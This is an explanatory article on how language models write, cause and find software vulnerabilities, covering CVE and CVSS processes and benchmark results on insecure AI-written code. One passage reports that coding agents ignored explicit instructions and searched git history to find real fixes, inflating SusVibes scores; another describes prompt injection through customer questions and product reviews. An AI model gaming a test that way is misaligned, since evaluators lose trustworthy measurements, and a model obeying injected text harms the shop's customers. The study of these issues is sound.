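# Security vulnerabilities that large language models write, cause and find in software, and how they are reported and classified

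## What is a software vulnerability, and how can a language model be involved in one?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program that someone can use to break its security by reading or altering other people's data or by making the program stop working. Since 1999, a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given known vulnerabilities their own identifiers, so that people who find, fix and defend against a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are involved in vulnerabilities in three ways. They write code that contains flaws, other programs act on their output without checking it, and security researchers use them to find flaws that people had missed.

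### A flaw in a small web shop

Take a small web shop program that merchants download and install on their own sites. A customer who has logged in can search past orders by the name of an item. The program keeps the orders in a database and fetches them with SQL, the language in which programs query most databases. A programmer in a hurry might build the query by joining pieces of text:

```python
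query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer +
         "' AND item = '" + item + "'")
db.execute(query)
```

Here `customer` holds the name of the logged-in user and `item` holds whatever that user typed into the search box. A search for "kettle" works, but a search containing a single quote can cause problems because SQL uses single quotes to mark the beginning and end of a piece of text. *CWE-89*, an entry in the list of common programming mistakes maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, whose apostrophe ends the text too early and breaks the command. An attacker types the quote on purpose and adds SQL after it, for instance a condition that is true for every row. The database receives all of this as one command and returns every customer's orders. Depending on the database and the permissions of the shop's account in it, an attacker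 may also be able to change or delete records, or run commands on the server.

This mistake is SQL injection. Two changed lines remove it:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?"
db.execute(query, (customer, item))
```

This is a parameterised query. The program now sends the database a command with placeholders for the values, and sends the values separately. The structure of the command is fixed by the time the search text arrives, so the database treats a quote in that text as an ordinary character to search for. MITRE rates this above the older practice of filtering out dangerous characters, since attackers find ways around lists of forbidden input and a strict filter would reject legitimate names such as O'Reilly.

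In this field, a weakness is a general type of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives each type a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. A vulnerability is one occurrence of such a mistake in one product, here the search function of the web shop. The terms were once less clearly separated, and NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, reproduces an older CVE definition that calls a vulnerability "a weakness in the computational logic". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) instead define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product, which an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. By this definition, a snippet that joins strings as above always has the weakness CWE-89, even in a classroom exercise, but it is a vulnerability only in a product where an attacker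 can exploit it. Much of the research on language models counts weaknesses in snippets, so its totals are not counts of vulnerabilities.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the search box has a flaw. She installs the shop on her own computer, creates two customers, and finds a search text that shows one customer the other's orders. That text is a proof of concept, an input or program that shows the flaw is real and can be triggered. An exploit uses the flaw for an attacker's purpose, such as copying customer records out of live shops. The two may differ by only a few lines, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks at how the code was used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, and a proof of concept alone does not count.

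### From a private report to a public record

The researcher would normally write to the shop's maintainers privately and wait to publish until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is customary in the field, but the CVE Program does not require it and acknowledges that its members work under a variety of disclosure policies.

The flaw then needs an identifier. MITRE runs the CVE Program and CISA pays for it, but most identifiers are assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to do so within an agreed scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026 and about 327,000 CVE records. Many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the maker, has the right of first refusal.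 If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the number.

The maker of a small web shop is probably not a CNA. According to MITRE, such a maker should ask MITRE's "CNA of last resort" for an identifier, and the researcher may ask instead if the maker refuses or does not answer. The CVE Program reserves identifiers that begin with CVE-1900- for examples, so the shop's flaw can be CVE-1900-0001.

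Vulnerabilities are counted by whether they can be fixed independently. If the same mistake is in the shop's search page and its returns page, and the maintainers can fix each one separately, the rules recommend two identifiers. If ten other products include the shop's search code, a flaw in that code gets one identifier shared by all of them. The rules advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, and forbid them for flaws planted for teaching or research. A flaw in a company's internal tool can therefore do damage without appearing in the public count.

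Once the flaw is public, the CNA has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name an affected product, describe the flaw in prose, link to at least one public reference and specify the type or cause, for which the rules recommend a CWE number. Since August 2026, a CNA that lacks the information may leave the type unspecified for a time. The rules don't require a severity score, but many CNAs supply one using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by a non-profit called FIRST and rates severity from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high and 9.0 or above are critical.

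The score depends on several judgements about the flaw. Suppose that any customer with a login can trigger CVE-1900-0001 over the internet, without special conditions or a victim's help, and that it exposes all the data but lets nobody change anything. Version 3.1 of the formula then gives 6.5, a medium score. If the search box works without a login, the score is 7.5, which is high. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes a worst-case rule that gives a flaw 10.0 if the software's maker publishes no details about it. The same page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score describes only the flaw, not how many people run the shop software or whether anyone is attacking it.

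The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, copies new CVE records, usually within an hour according to NVD. For years, its staff tried to add a CWE type, a CVSS score and a list of affected versions to each one. In April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST stopped trying to do this for every record (NIST, 2026). NVD still lists them all, but its staff now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). NIST also stopped routinely adding its own score where a CNA has already given one. A flaw in a little-known web shop probably falls outside all three groups, so most readers will see the type and score its CNA chose, whether or not they are accurate.

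The last step in the public process is a listing in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which has existed since 2021 and covers only a few flaws. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, if there is reliable evidence of attacks, and if defenders have something clear to do about it, such as installing an update. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw does not. The catalogue has more than 1,300 entries, fewer than one for every hundred CVE records. US agencies nonetheless give known exploitation more weight than the CVSS score. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June sets their patching priorities by four factors: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Infosecurity Magazine's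 *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* notes that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS.

### The same flaw with a language model involved

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, including a great deal of source code, to predict what text comes next. Given some input, it produces a continuation piece by piece, which can be an essay, a database query or a bug report. The output is only text, so something else has to run the query or send the report. In a coding agent, a surrounding program lets the model read and edit files and run commands, feeds the results back into its input, and repeats until the programming task is done. The model's instructions and the material it works on arrive in one stream of text, much as the command and the search term did in the flawed query.

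In the simplest case, the shop's programmer asks an assistant for a function that searches a customer's orders, gets the version that joins strings, sees that it finds the kettle, and ships it. The result is the same vulnerability as CVE-1900-0001, with the same CWE number and the same two-line fix. The people who published the product are still responsible for it. Prevention is different, because the maintainers can repair their own copy, but only the model's developer can make the model less likely to give the same function to the next programmer. To blame the model, someone needs more evidence than a proof of concept, because they have to know that the model wrote the line. To claim that models make software less safe, they also have to know how often people make the same mistake on the same task. CVE records are little help because they aren't required to include who or what wrote the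 faulty code.

The flaw can also arise while the shop is running. Suppose that the merchant wants customers to ask about their orders in plain English, and the programmer adds this:

```python
query = model.complete("Write an SQL query that answers: " + question)
db.execute(query)
```

The model, not a person, writes a new query for each customer, and a customer can word a question so that the model writes a query for everybody's orders. If the program also includes product reviews in the model's input, a review can contain instructions for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Running the model's answer unchecked is a separate mistake, called improper output handling, and it is what lets the attack reach the database.

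Placeholders alone do not solve this, because they stop a value from becoming part of a command, and here the model writes the whole command. The programmer has to limit what the command can reach, for instance with a database account that can read only the current customer's orders, or let the model choose from a short list of queries written by a person and pass the item name as a parameter. MITRE recommends both measures, in general form, against ordinary SQL injection. Because a model can be connected safely in these ways, the fault on most interpretations lies with the shop. Under the CVE Program's rule for products that are vulnerable through their use of another product, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if a secure way of using the other product exists. The vulnerability is harder to demonstrate than one in a fixed line of code, since a model may answer the same question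 differently on the next attempt. A single harmless answer is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a tester has to report how often the attack works.

In the remaining case, the model finds a flaw that a person wrote. Suppose a volunteer wrote the shop's search function by hand in 2012, and nobody has looked at it since. Someone points a coding agent at the shop's source code, and the agent reads the function, starts a test copy, tries a few searches and returns a proof of concept. Whoever maintains the shop now, possibly one person with a day job, has to fix the volunteer's mistake. The maintainer needs a proof of concept that works on the current release and some assurance that the flaw hasn't already been publicly reported. Models can also confidently report flaws that don't exist. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose branch coordinates vulnerability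 response, said at a conference in April 2026 that some of the new AI tools help discover valid vulnerabilities while others may be finding things of less value.

Evidence about one of these situations does not carry over to the others. A model that finds many old vulnerabilities in other people's software may still write new ones when a programmer asks it for a search function. A model that always writes parameterised queries can still empty a database if the program around it runs any query a stranger persuades the model to write. One vulnerability can also involve two of these situations, as when one model writes the shop's search function and another later finds the vulnerability in it. That vulnerability counts both as one a model wrote and as one a model found, and each claim needs its own evidence.

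## How often do language models write vulnerable code when researchers test them?

Researchers test models by giving them programming tasks in which a careless solution would contain a known weakness, then checking the code they write. In one of the hardest tests, from October 2026, the best coding agent produced code that both worked and resisted attack on 25.1% of the tasks. In a longer series by the security company Veracode, the average model passes a security scan about 55% of the time, a figure that has hardly moved in two years. The two tests use different tasks and graders, and neither measures what share of AI-written code overall is vulnerable.

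### How a test works

To turn the order search from CVE-1900-0001 into a test, a researcher deletes the search function from the shop's program and writes a description of what it should do. The function should take the logged-in customer and a search text and return that customer's matching orders. The model gets the description and the rest of the program and writes a new function. The description doesn't mention quotation marks, SQL injection or security in general, because researchers want to know what a model does when the user only asks for a working search box.

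An oracle then determines whether the function counts as correct and whether it counts as vulnerable. To check correctness, researchers write functional tests that run the program on ordinary input, so a search for "kettle" has to return this customer's kettles and nothing else. To check security, they can attack the running program, here with a search text meant to expose another customer's orders. They can also run a static analysis tool, or scanner, which reads the source code and reports dangerous patterns such as a query built by joining strings. A third option is to have an expert or another language model read the code.

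The functional pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model's solution passes the functional tests. The security pass rate is the share on which it passes the security tests, and the joint rate is the share on which the same solution passes both.

The security pass rate misleads on its own because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. If the shop's search function returns an empty list whatever the customer types, no search text will ever expose anybody's orders. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, make this point about their own scores and treat the joint rate as the main result. Some invented figures show how large the effect can be:

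| Out of 100 tasks | Model A | Model B | Empty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Resists the attack | 35 | 85 | 100 |
| Works and resists the attack | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Model B has a much higher security pass rate than model A, but 55 of its 85 passes are broken programs that crash before they reach the database. The empty program gets a perfect security score. The joint rate counts only programs that both work and are secure, which corrects for both problems and puts A and B level at 30%. However, it doesn't show that a user who tries out each program and ships whatever works would ship 60 vulnerable programs from model A and 10 from model B. For this reason some papers also give the share of working solutions that are secure, which is 33% for A and 75% for B. The same experiment can therefore yield several different percentages,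 and it is seldom clear which one a headline gives.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, in June 2021. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had tested its security by August, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that a naive completion could contain a particular weakness, mostly from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types. Some were small variations on a single SQL injection task, and some asked for hardware designs. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

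The researchers graded the programs with CodeQL, a scanner that GitHub owns, and inspected by hand the cases that CodeQL could not handle. They looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, and counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained that weakness. The 40% is therefore the share of Copilot's suggestions that had a specific weakness in places where the researchers expected it. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit the weakness. They also did not test whether the programs worked, so the study gives no rate for working programs or for programs that were both working and secure.

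Later tests ask for much more code and run the result. *BaxBench*, which researchers at ETH Zurich, UC Berkeley and elsewhere presented in 2025, asks a model for a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. It has 392 tasks across six programming languages, according to Wu and colleagues. The test runs expert-written exploits against the server the model built. According to the project's website in February 2026, 62% of the best model's solutions were incorrect or vulnerable, and the other 38% were both correct and secure. On average across models, around half of the working solutions were insecure.

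Changing a large existing project is harder than writing a backend from scratch. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for such changes. Vibe coding means telling an agent what a program should do and accepting its code with little supervision. The benchmark has 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. In each case, the human programmers who first added the feature introduced a vulnerability. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and agent program. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, wrote working code most often, solving 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure.

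In slides for ICML 2026, Zhao restated this result as 79.3% of correct solutions being insecure, and reported an average secure rate below 10% across all 12 combinations. By subtraction, about 45% of all tasks ended in working but vulnerable code.

Newer models do better on SusVibes, mostly because more of their code works. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran four of them in three agent programs each and averaged the results. The models produced working code on 44% to 82% of tasks, and code that was both working and secure on 12% to 21%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest rate of working code, scored 81.9% and 20.8% on these measures, so about a quarter of its working solutions were secure, compared with about a fifth for Claude 4 Sonnet.

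The security vendor Endor Labs keeps a public SusVibes leaderboard for commercial agents. Its post introducing the leaderboard, *Is AI Coding Safe?*, reported that newer agents had ignored explicit instructions and searched the project's git history, the record of past changes, to work out the real fix. This inflated their scores, so the company added a step that detects the behaviour and corrects for it. Endor Labs' *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that OpenAI's Codex agent with that model scored 70.9% for functionality and 23.5% for security. The highest security score among 23 combinations of agent and model was 29.1%, for the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

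Codex's secure rates over three model generations, 21.8%, 22.4% and 23.5%, are too close to support Endor Labs' description of its progress as consistent. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recommends a margin of 2 to 3 points on every score, after the company ran 20 of the tasks ten times each. In March 2026, the company had also listed Codex with GPT-5.4, the oldest of the three models, at 17.3%. The score for the same agent and model therefore rose by 4.5 points, more than the 1.7-point gain across generations.

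Veracode's series covers the most models, more than 150 as of its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), all tested on the same 80 tasks. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each pairing. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting (a web page that passes an attacker's script on to a visitor's browser), log injection (input that forges entries in a program's log) and outdated cryptographic algorithms. In each task the model completes a function from a comment that either secure or insecure code would satisfy. Veracode's own scanner then checks the result.

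Between 2023 and spring 2026, the share of outputs with valid syntax rose from about 50% to over 95%, but the share that passed the security scan stayed between 45% and 55%. In August 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reported a new average security pass rate of 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 models on the summer leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

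The average includes two weaknesses that models mostly avoid, with pass rates in the spring update of 82% for SQL injection and 86% for cryptography, and two that they mostly don't, with 15% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection. Leaving out log injection would raise the average of the four by more than ten points. The four rates by weakness average 49% and the four rates by language average about 52%, but the headline rate is 55%. With equal numbers of tasks in every group these should agree, so Veracode probably calculated the breakdowns over a different set of models from the headline.

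Veracode checks whether code has valid syntax, but not whether it does what the comment describes. A function that compiles and does nothing would probably pass both the syntax and security tests. Veracode's results are therefore closer to a security pass rate than to the share of code that is both correct and secure, and its 55% is not comparable with the 38% in *BaxBench* or the 11.8% in SusVibes.

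### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues work at the National University of Singapore and at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They started from 150 scenarios, each a real vulnerability in a program with its known fix. Public CVE records supplied 115 of them, and security experts made the other 35, all Java applications, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. The scenarios cover seven languages and 24 weakness types.

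The researchers turned each scenario into tasks of three sizes, 450 tasks in total. In a function task, they removed only the functions that the real fix changed, and the agent has to write 155 lines on average to fill them in. In a file task, they removed every file that the fix touched. These tasks need 1,782 lines on average, although half need 480 or fewer. In a repository task, they removed the whole source code if it came to less than 8,000 lines, and otherwise a related group of files up to that limit. The agent then has to write 4,120 lines on average. At every size, the agent receives a specification of what the code should do, with no mention of security. When it stops, a separate machine rebuilds the project and runs tests that the agent has never seen, on average 11 functional tests and 7 security tests, each of which attacks the running program.

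Faulty tests can make models look better or worse than they are, so Wu and colleagues checked their tests on solutions whose correct grade they already knew. The real fix had to pass both sets of tests on every task, and an agent that changed nothing had to fail both. That agent passed at least one set on 8 of 762 candidate tasks, mostly because the program could not start without the missing code, so attacks on it failed. The team dropped the scenarios containing these tasks.

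Another control added the lines of the real fix to the vulnerable code as comments. Comments don't change what a program does, so the attack should still succeed, and a security test that passes this version must be checking the program's text. The researchers had found this problem in the collection of CVE tasks they drew on, where many security tests searched the source code for a keyword and one set passed after a single comment line was added. They rewrote the tests for every scenario they took from the collection, with help from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max model.

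Six agents attempted each task once, at their highest reasoning setting, without internet access and with a limit of 500 turns. A turn is one step in which the agent reads, writes or runs something. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, among solutions that work | Scenarios secure at all three sizes |
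|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Claude Fable 5 wrote 410 working solutions, of which 297 were vulnerable. Kimi K3 wrote working code slightly more often than any other model and secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote code that was both working and secure less often than Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but only because it failed more functional tests. Its working solutions were secure about as often as theirs. Only 40 of 2,700 attempts were secure but didn't work, because the researchers wrote the security tests so that a program that doesn't run fails them.

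The difference between a secure and a vulnerable solution can be small. In one task, agents must write the missing part of a Java program that attaches storage to a server by running an operating system command. The specification gives the command but not how the program should start it. Four agents passed the parts of the command as a list of separate arguments. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 joined them into one line of text for the command shell, the same kind of mistake as in the shop's SQL. All six solutions passed the 12 functional tests, but in these two, the shell would also run a second command attached to a stored folder name.

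The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 scenarios in at least one size, but only 18 (the 12% in the table) in all three. Some of this may be chance, since each agent had one attempt per task. The models also succeeded on different tasks, and 198 of the 450 tasks were secured by at least one of the six.

The share of working solutions fell for every model as the tasks grew from function size to repository size, from 93.3% to 88.7% for Claude Fable 5 and from 84.0% to 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The joint rate rose for some models and fell for others, although Wu and colleagues write that it is flat or rising with size for every model. It rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5, and by about a percentage point for Kimi K3. It fell by about a percentage point for Qwen3.8-Max, from 24.7% to 22.0% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.7% to 16.0%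 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell partly because it finished fewer of the large tasks. On the 52 scenarios that all six models got working at every size, its rate stayed near 25%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 23.1% to 42.3%. These results suggest that larger assignments do not generally make an agent's code less secure, and may make the strongest models' code more secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the vulnerable structure around it.

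More turns did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 used about twice as many and secured fewer. The six models differ in many other ways, so comparing solutions from the same model gives better evidence. For the same model and task size, secure solutions took about as many turns as vulnerable ones, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took markedly more turns on the repository tasks they secured. Most of the extra work apparently went into making the program run.

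### Scanners and exploits disagree

Pearce and colleagues and Veracode relied mainly on scanners, while the benchmarks for agents run attacks or other security tests. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) graded the same programs both ways. They had built 145 tasks from CVE records in 51 projects to study how the code a model sees affects the code it writes. Each task has functional tests and an exploit that had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the fixed one. To check that the tests would accept a different fix, a reviewer who had not seen the official one wrote a secure solution for each task, and 143 of the 145 passed. For the scanner verdict, the team used CodeQL and a similar tool, Joern, set to look for each task's weakness, and ignored alarms that did not involve the model's code.

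Six models produced 28,984 programs that passed the functional tests. The two kinds of oracle graded them as follows:

| | Exploit failed | Exploit worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 | 13,916 |
| Scanner alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 | 15,068 |
| Total | 7,039 | 21,945 | 28,984 |

The scanner and the exploits disagreed on 10,679 programs, or 36.8%. Exploits worked on 87% of the programs that the scanner flagged (its precision), but the scanner flagged only 60% of the exploitable programs (its recall). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two graders who flagged programs at random, at the same rates as the scanner and the exploits, would agree on about 51%. The actual agreement of 63.2% is about a quarter of the way from 51% to 100%.

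The scanner flagged 52% of the working programs, while exploits succeeded against 76%. It missed off-by-one errors in bounds checks, for example. It also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the exploit, though Yu and colleagues point out that some of these may contain a vulnerability that their exploit doesn't trigger. When the researchers tried three variants of each exploit on 40 tasks, the variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. Because a successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable but a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe, the exploit figures are more likely too low than too high.

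Correcting for scanner errors raises some of the older results but barely changes others. If p is the true share of vulnerable programs, a scanner with these error rates flags a share 0.60p + 0.27(1 − p) of all programs. The 40% alarm rate that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot corresponds to a true share of about 39%, because false alarms and missed flaws roughly cancel out. The 45% alarm rate in Veracode's spring update corresponds to about 55%. Yu and colleagues also ran the scanners on the original vulnerable and fixed versions of the code, and the scanners missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the fixed ones. With those error rates, 40% still becomes 39%, and 45% becomes 46%.

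Scanner errors are a larger problem for comparisons between models and over time. In the formula above, the alarm rate changes by only 0.33 points for each one-point change in the true share of vulnerable code. If that share had fallen by ten points since 2023, such a scanner would show a drop of about three, which changes in the mix of models could easily hide. Veracode's flat line is therefore weaker evidence of no progress than it looks. Veracode's error rates are probably lower than these because it uses its own scanner on short functions, where dangerous patterns are easier to spot, but its spring update does not report any error rates.

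Scanners can also rank competing approaches in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of choosing which project code a model sees, once using a scanner and once using exploits. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scanner tended to rank approaches higher if their code contained defensive patterns, whether or not those patterns stopped the attack.

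Some researchers use a language model to look for weaknesses that scanners miss. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven assistants on 81 Python prompts that other researchers had derived from the scenarios of Pearce and colleagues. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weakness types, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the code for those. It is unclear how reliable this method is. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.2 judged code correctly 61% of the time when it read the source and 88% when it read a record of what the program did under attack.

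Morkonda and colleagues conclude that all seven assistants write vulnerable code and that most of the flaws are of critical or high severity. The severity result follows largely from the study's design, because they gave each weakness type a fixed severity in advance, and 75 of the 81 prompts target a type they had rated critical or high.

### What the rates do not measure

All of these tests choose tasks where a flaw is likely. Pearce and colleagues wrote scenarios that invite one, and Zhao and colleagues took features that a programmer had already implemented insecurely. Wu and colleagues ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the project and the number of files and lines that the fix changed, then took the hardest in each language. Hard tasks help a benchmark separate strong models from each other, but a joint rate of 25% on them does not mean that three quarters of everything an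 agent writes is broken or vulnerable. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats dates, gives an attacker very little to exploit.

The choice of tasks can reverse which vulnerability models avoid more often. In Veracode's tests, models avoid SQL injection 82% of the time and cross-site scripting 15% of the time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 24% of working solutions were secure where the risk was SQL injection, and 35% where it was cross-site scripting. Wu and colleagues tested only 14 scenarios, and the two studies used different graders, so neither order is certain. Still, the claim that models have largely learned to avoid SQL injection holds only for short functions with an obvious place for a parameterised query.

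These rates also don't show whether models write less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues included a feature in SusVibes only if the original programmers' version was vulnerable, so those programmers have a secure rate of zero. Counting flaws in published projects is one way to compare models with people, but it also has difficulties.

On other points the tests are probably too lenient. Most of them check for one known vulnerability per task, and a solution that avoids it counts as secure even if it contains others. They also leave out many of the steps a programmer might take before release, such as asking for secure code, running a scanner or having a colleague review the change. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the joint rates of three of the four models they reran rose by 15 to 21 points.

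Models may also have seen the programs before. Most of the scenarios come from public projects, and when Wu and colleagues read through failed attempts, they found Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reproducing the original code from memory, including its vulnerability. A low score then partly reflects which version of a project the model remembers. Yu and colleagues checked for this by rewriting 40 of their tasks without changing what the code does and by examining recent vulnerabilities separately. The results hardly changed, though the researchers do not rule out an effect.

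Some of these measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Veracode sells scanners, and its spring update recommends that companies make scanning mandatory. Endor Labs also sells security tools. Veracode chose its own tasks, while Endor Labs uses the academic SusVibes tasks, and both companies decided how to present their results. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and other groups have found similar gaps between working and secure code.

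The Last Secure Code Benchmark has a different conflict of interest. Several of its authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests, drafted the specifications and was one of the six models tested. Wu and colleagues argue that its middle ranking shows no sign of an advantage. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows where it would have ranked on tests written by another model. Five security experts also checked every specification against the tests and the real fix, which is a better safeguard. On a sample of 30 tasks, a second expert reached the same verdict more than 93% of the time.

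## Why do language models write insecure code, and what reduces it?

Researchers point to four main causes. Models copy insecure code from their training data or from the project they are working on. Users seldom state security requirements. The code that protects a project is often in files the model has not read. Developers train models mainly to write code that works. The evidence is strongest for the effects of existing project code and unread files, because researchers have changed these one at a time and measured the effect. The remedies they have tested raise the share of code that is both working and secure by 1 to 25 percentage points, usually with little loss of function. These remedies help least when security depends on an unwritten rule.

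### Copying insecure code

Many of the programs that a model learns from contain mistakes, such as building a database query by joining strings. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in code-writing AI, lists reproducing insecure patterns from training data among the known risks. Wu and colleagues found a literal form of this in failed attempts where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated published code from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally even replaced a strict check with a lenient one.

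Word-for-word recall probably explains only part of the problem, since the share of secure code changed by at most 1.6 points when Yu and colleagues rewrote the tasks. A model could still have learned a general habit of writing insecure code from thousands of programs. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, once on cleaned code, and neither team did this.

The effect of nearby code is easier to test. In 74 of the 145 tasks that Yu and colleagues built from CVE records, the project contains other code that handles the same untrusted input, lacks the necessary check and is open to the same attack. In the web shop, this could be a returns page that joins strings, while the model has to write the search function. When the researchers added one such piece of code to the model's input and changed nothing else, the share of solutions that worked but were exploitable rose by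 6.3 percentage points, even though the input also contained the project's correct protective code. Unrelated code of the same length in the same position raised the share by 0.6 points.

### Requirements that the request leaves out

Most requests describe what a program should do but not what it must not allow. In one task from Wu and colleagues, the agent has to write the part of a Java application that imports archives of YAML text files. Kimi K3 read eleven of the project's files, wrote a class, and tested it with its own script of 33 checks. The class passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. It used a YAML library in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file specify which Java classes the server instantiates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed every test. All three models had the same specification, which did not state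 the security requirement, so the result depended on what each model knew and applied.

How often models fill such gaps depends on the kind of rule. Across the six models, 34% of attempts were working and secure when the risk was a memory error, which a bounds check in the same function can often prevent. The rate was 2.4% (3 of 126 attempts) when the server had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and 0.7% (1 of 144) when it had to withhold certain data. Careful programmers add bounds checks out of habit, but they can't know which data is confidential unless someone tells them.

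### Safeguards in other files

Sometimes a project already has the protection that a new function needs. CVE-2021-20205 is a flaw in libjpeg-turbo, an open-source image library. The library's GIF reader accepted images with a width of zero, which led to a division by zero. Its readers for other formats rejected such images. Yu and colleagues removed the code that reads a GIF's dimensions and had GPT-5.4 rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention zero. They repeated this with different parts of the library's code in the model's input.

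Four selections of code contained no check for zero. With each of them, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the functional tests but broke in every run when given a GIF of zero width. A fifth selection, found by searching for similar code, included the reader for Targa, another image format, and that reader had the check. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check, and the zero-width GIF did not break its code in any run. This was partly luck, because the search could equally have turned up a reader without the check.

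To find out how general the effect is, the team compared 13 ways of selecting project code. Eleven of them aim at working code, for example by finding similar functions or the definitions that a file imports. The other two aim at security. One adds advice drawn from vulnerability databases. The other traces the path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation and shows the model the code along it, including any checks. There were also six comparison conditions, such as showing only the unfinished file. With six models and three attempts per task, this came to 49,590 solutions. Some of the results, in percent:

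| Code shown besides the unfinished file | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 12.6 | 44.3 |
| Selection for function, highest working rate | 65.1 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
| Selection for function, highest secure rate | 63.8 | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| As much of the project as fits (about 118,000 tokens, or word fragments) | 60.9 | 12.1 | 48.8 |
| Advice from vulnerability databases | 58.8 | 16.8 | 42.0 |
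| Path from untrusted input | 61.2 | 18.1 | 43.1 |
| Safeguards and attack path that experts picked out | 62.3 | 24.8 | 37.5 |

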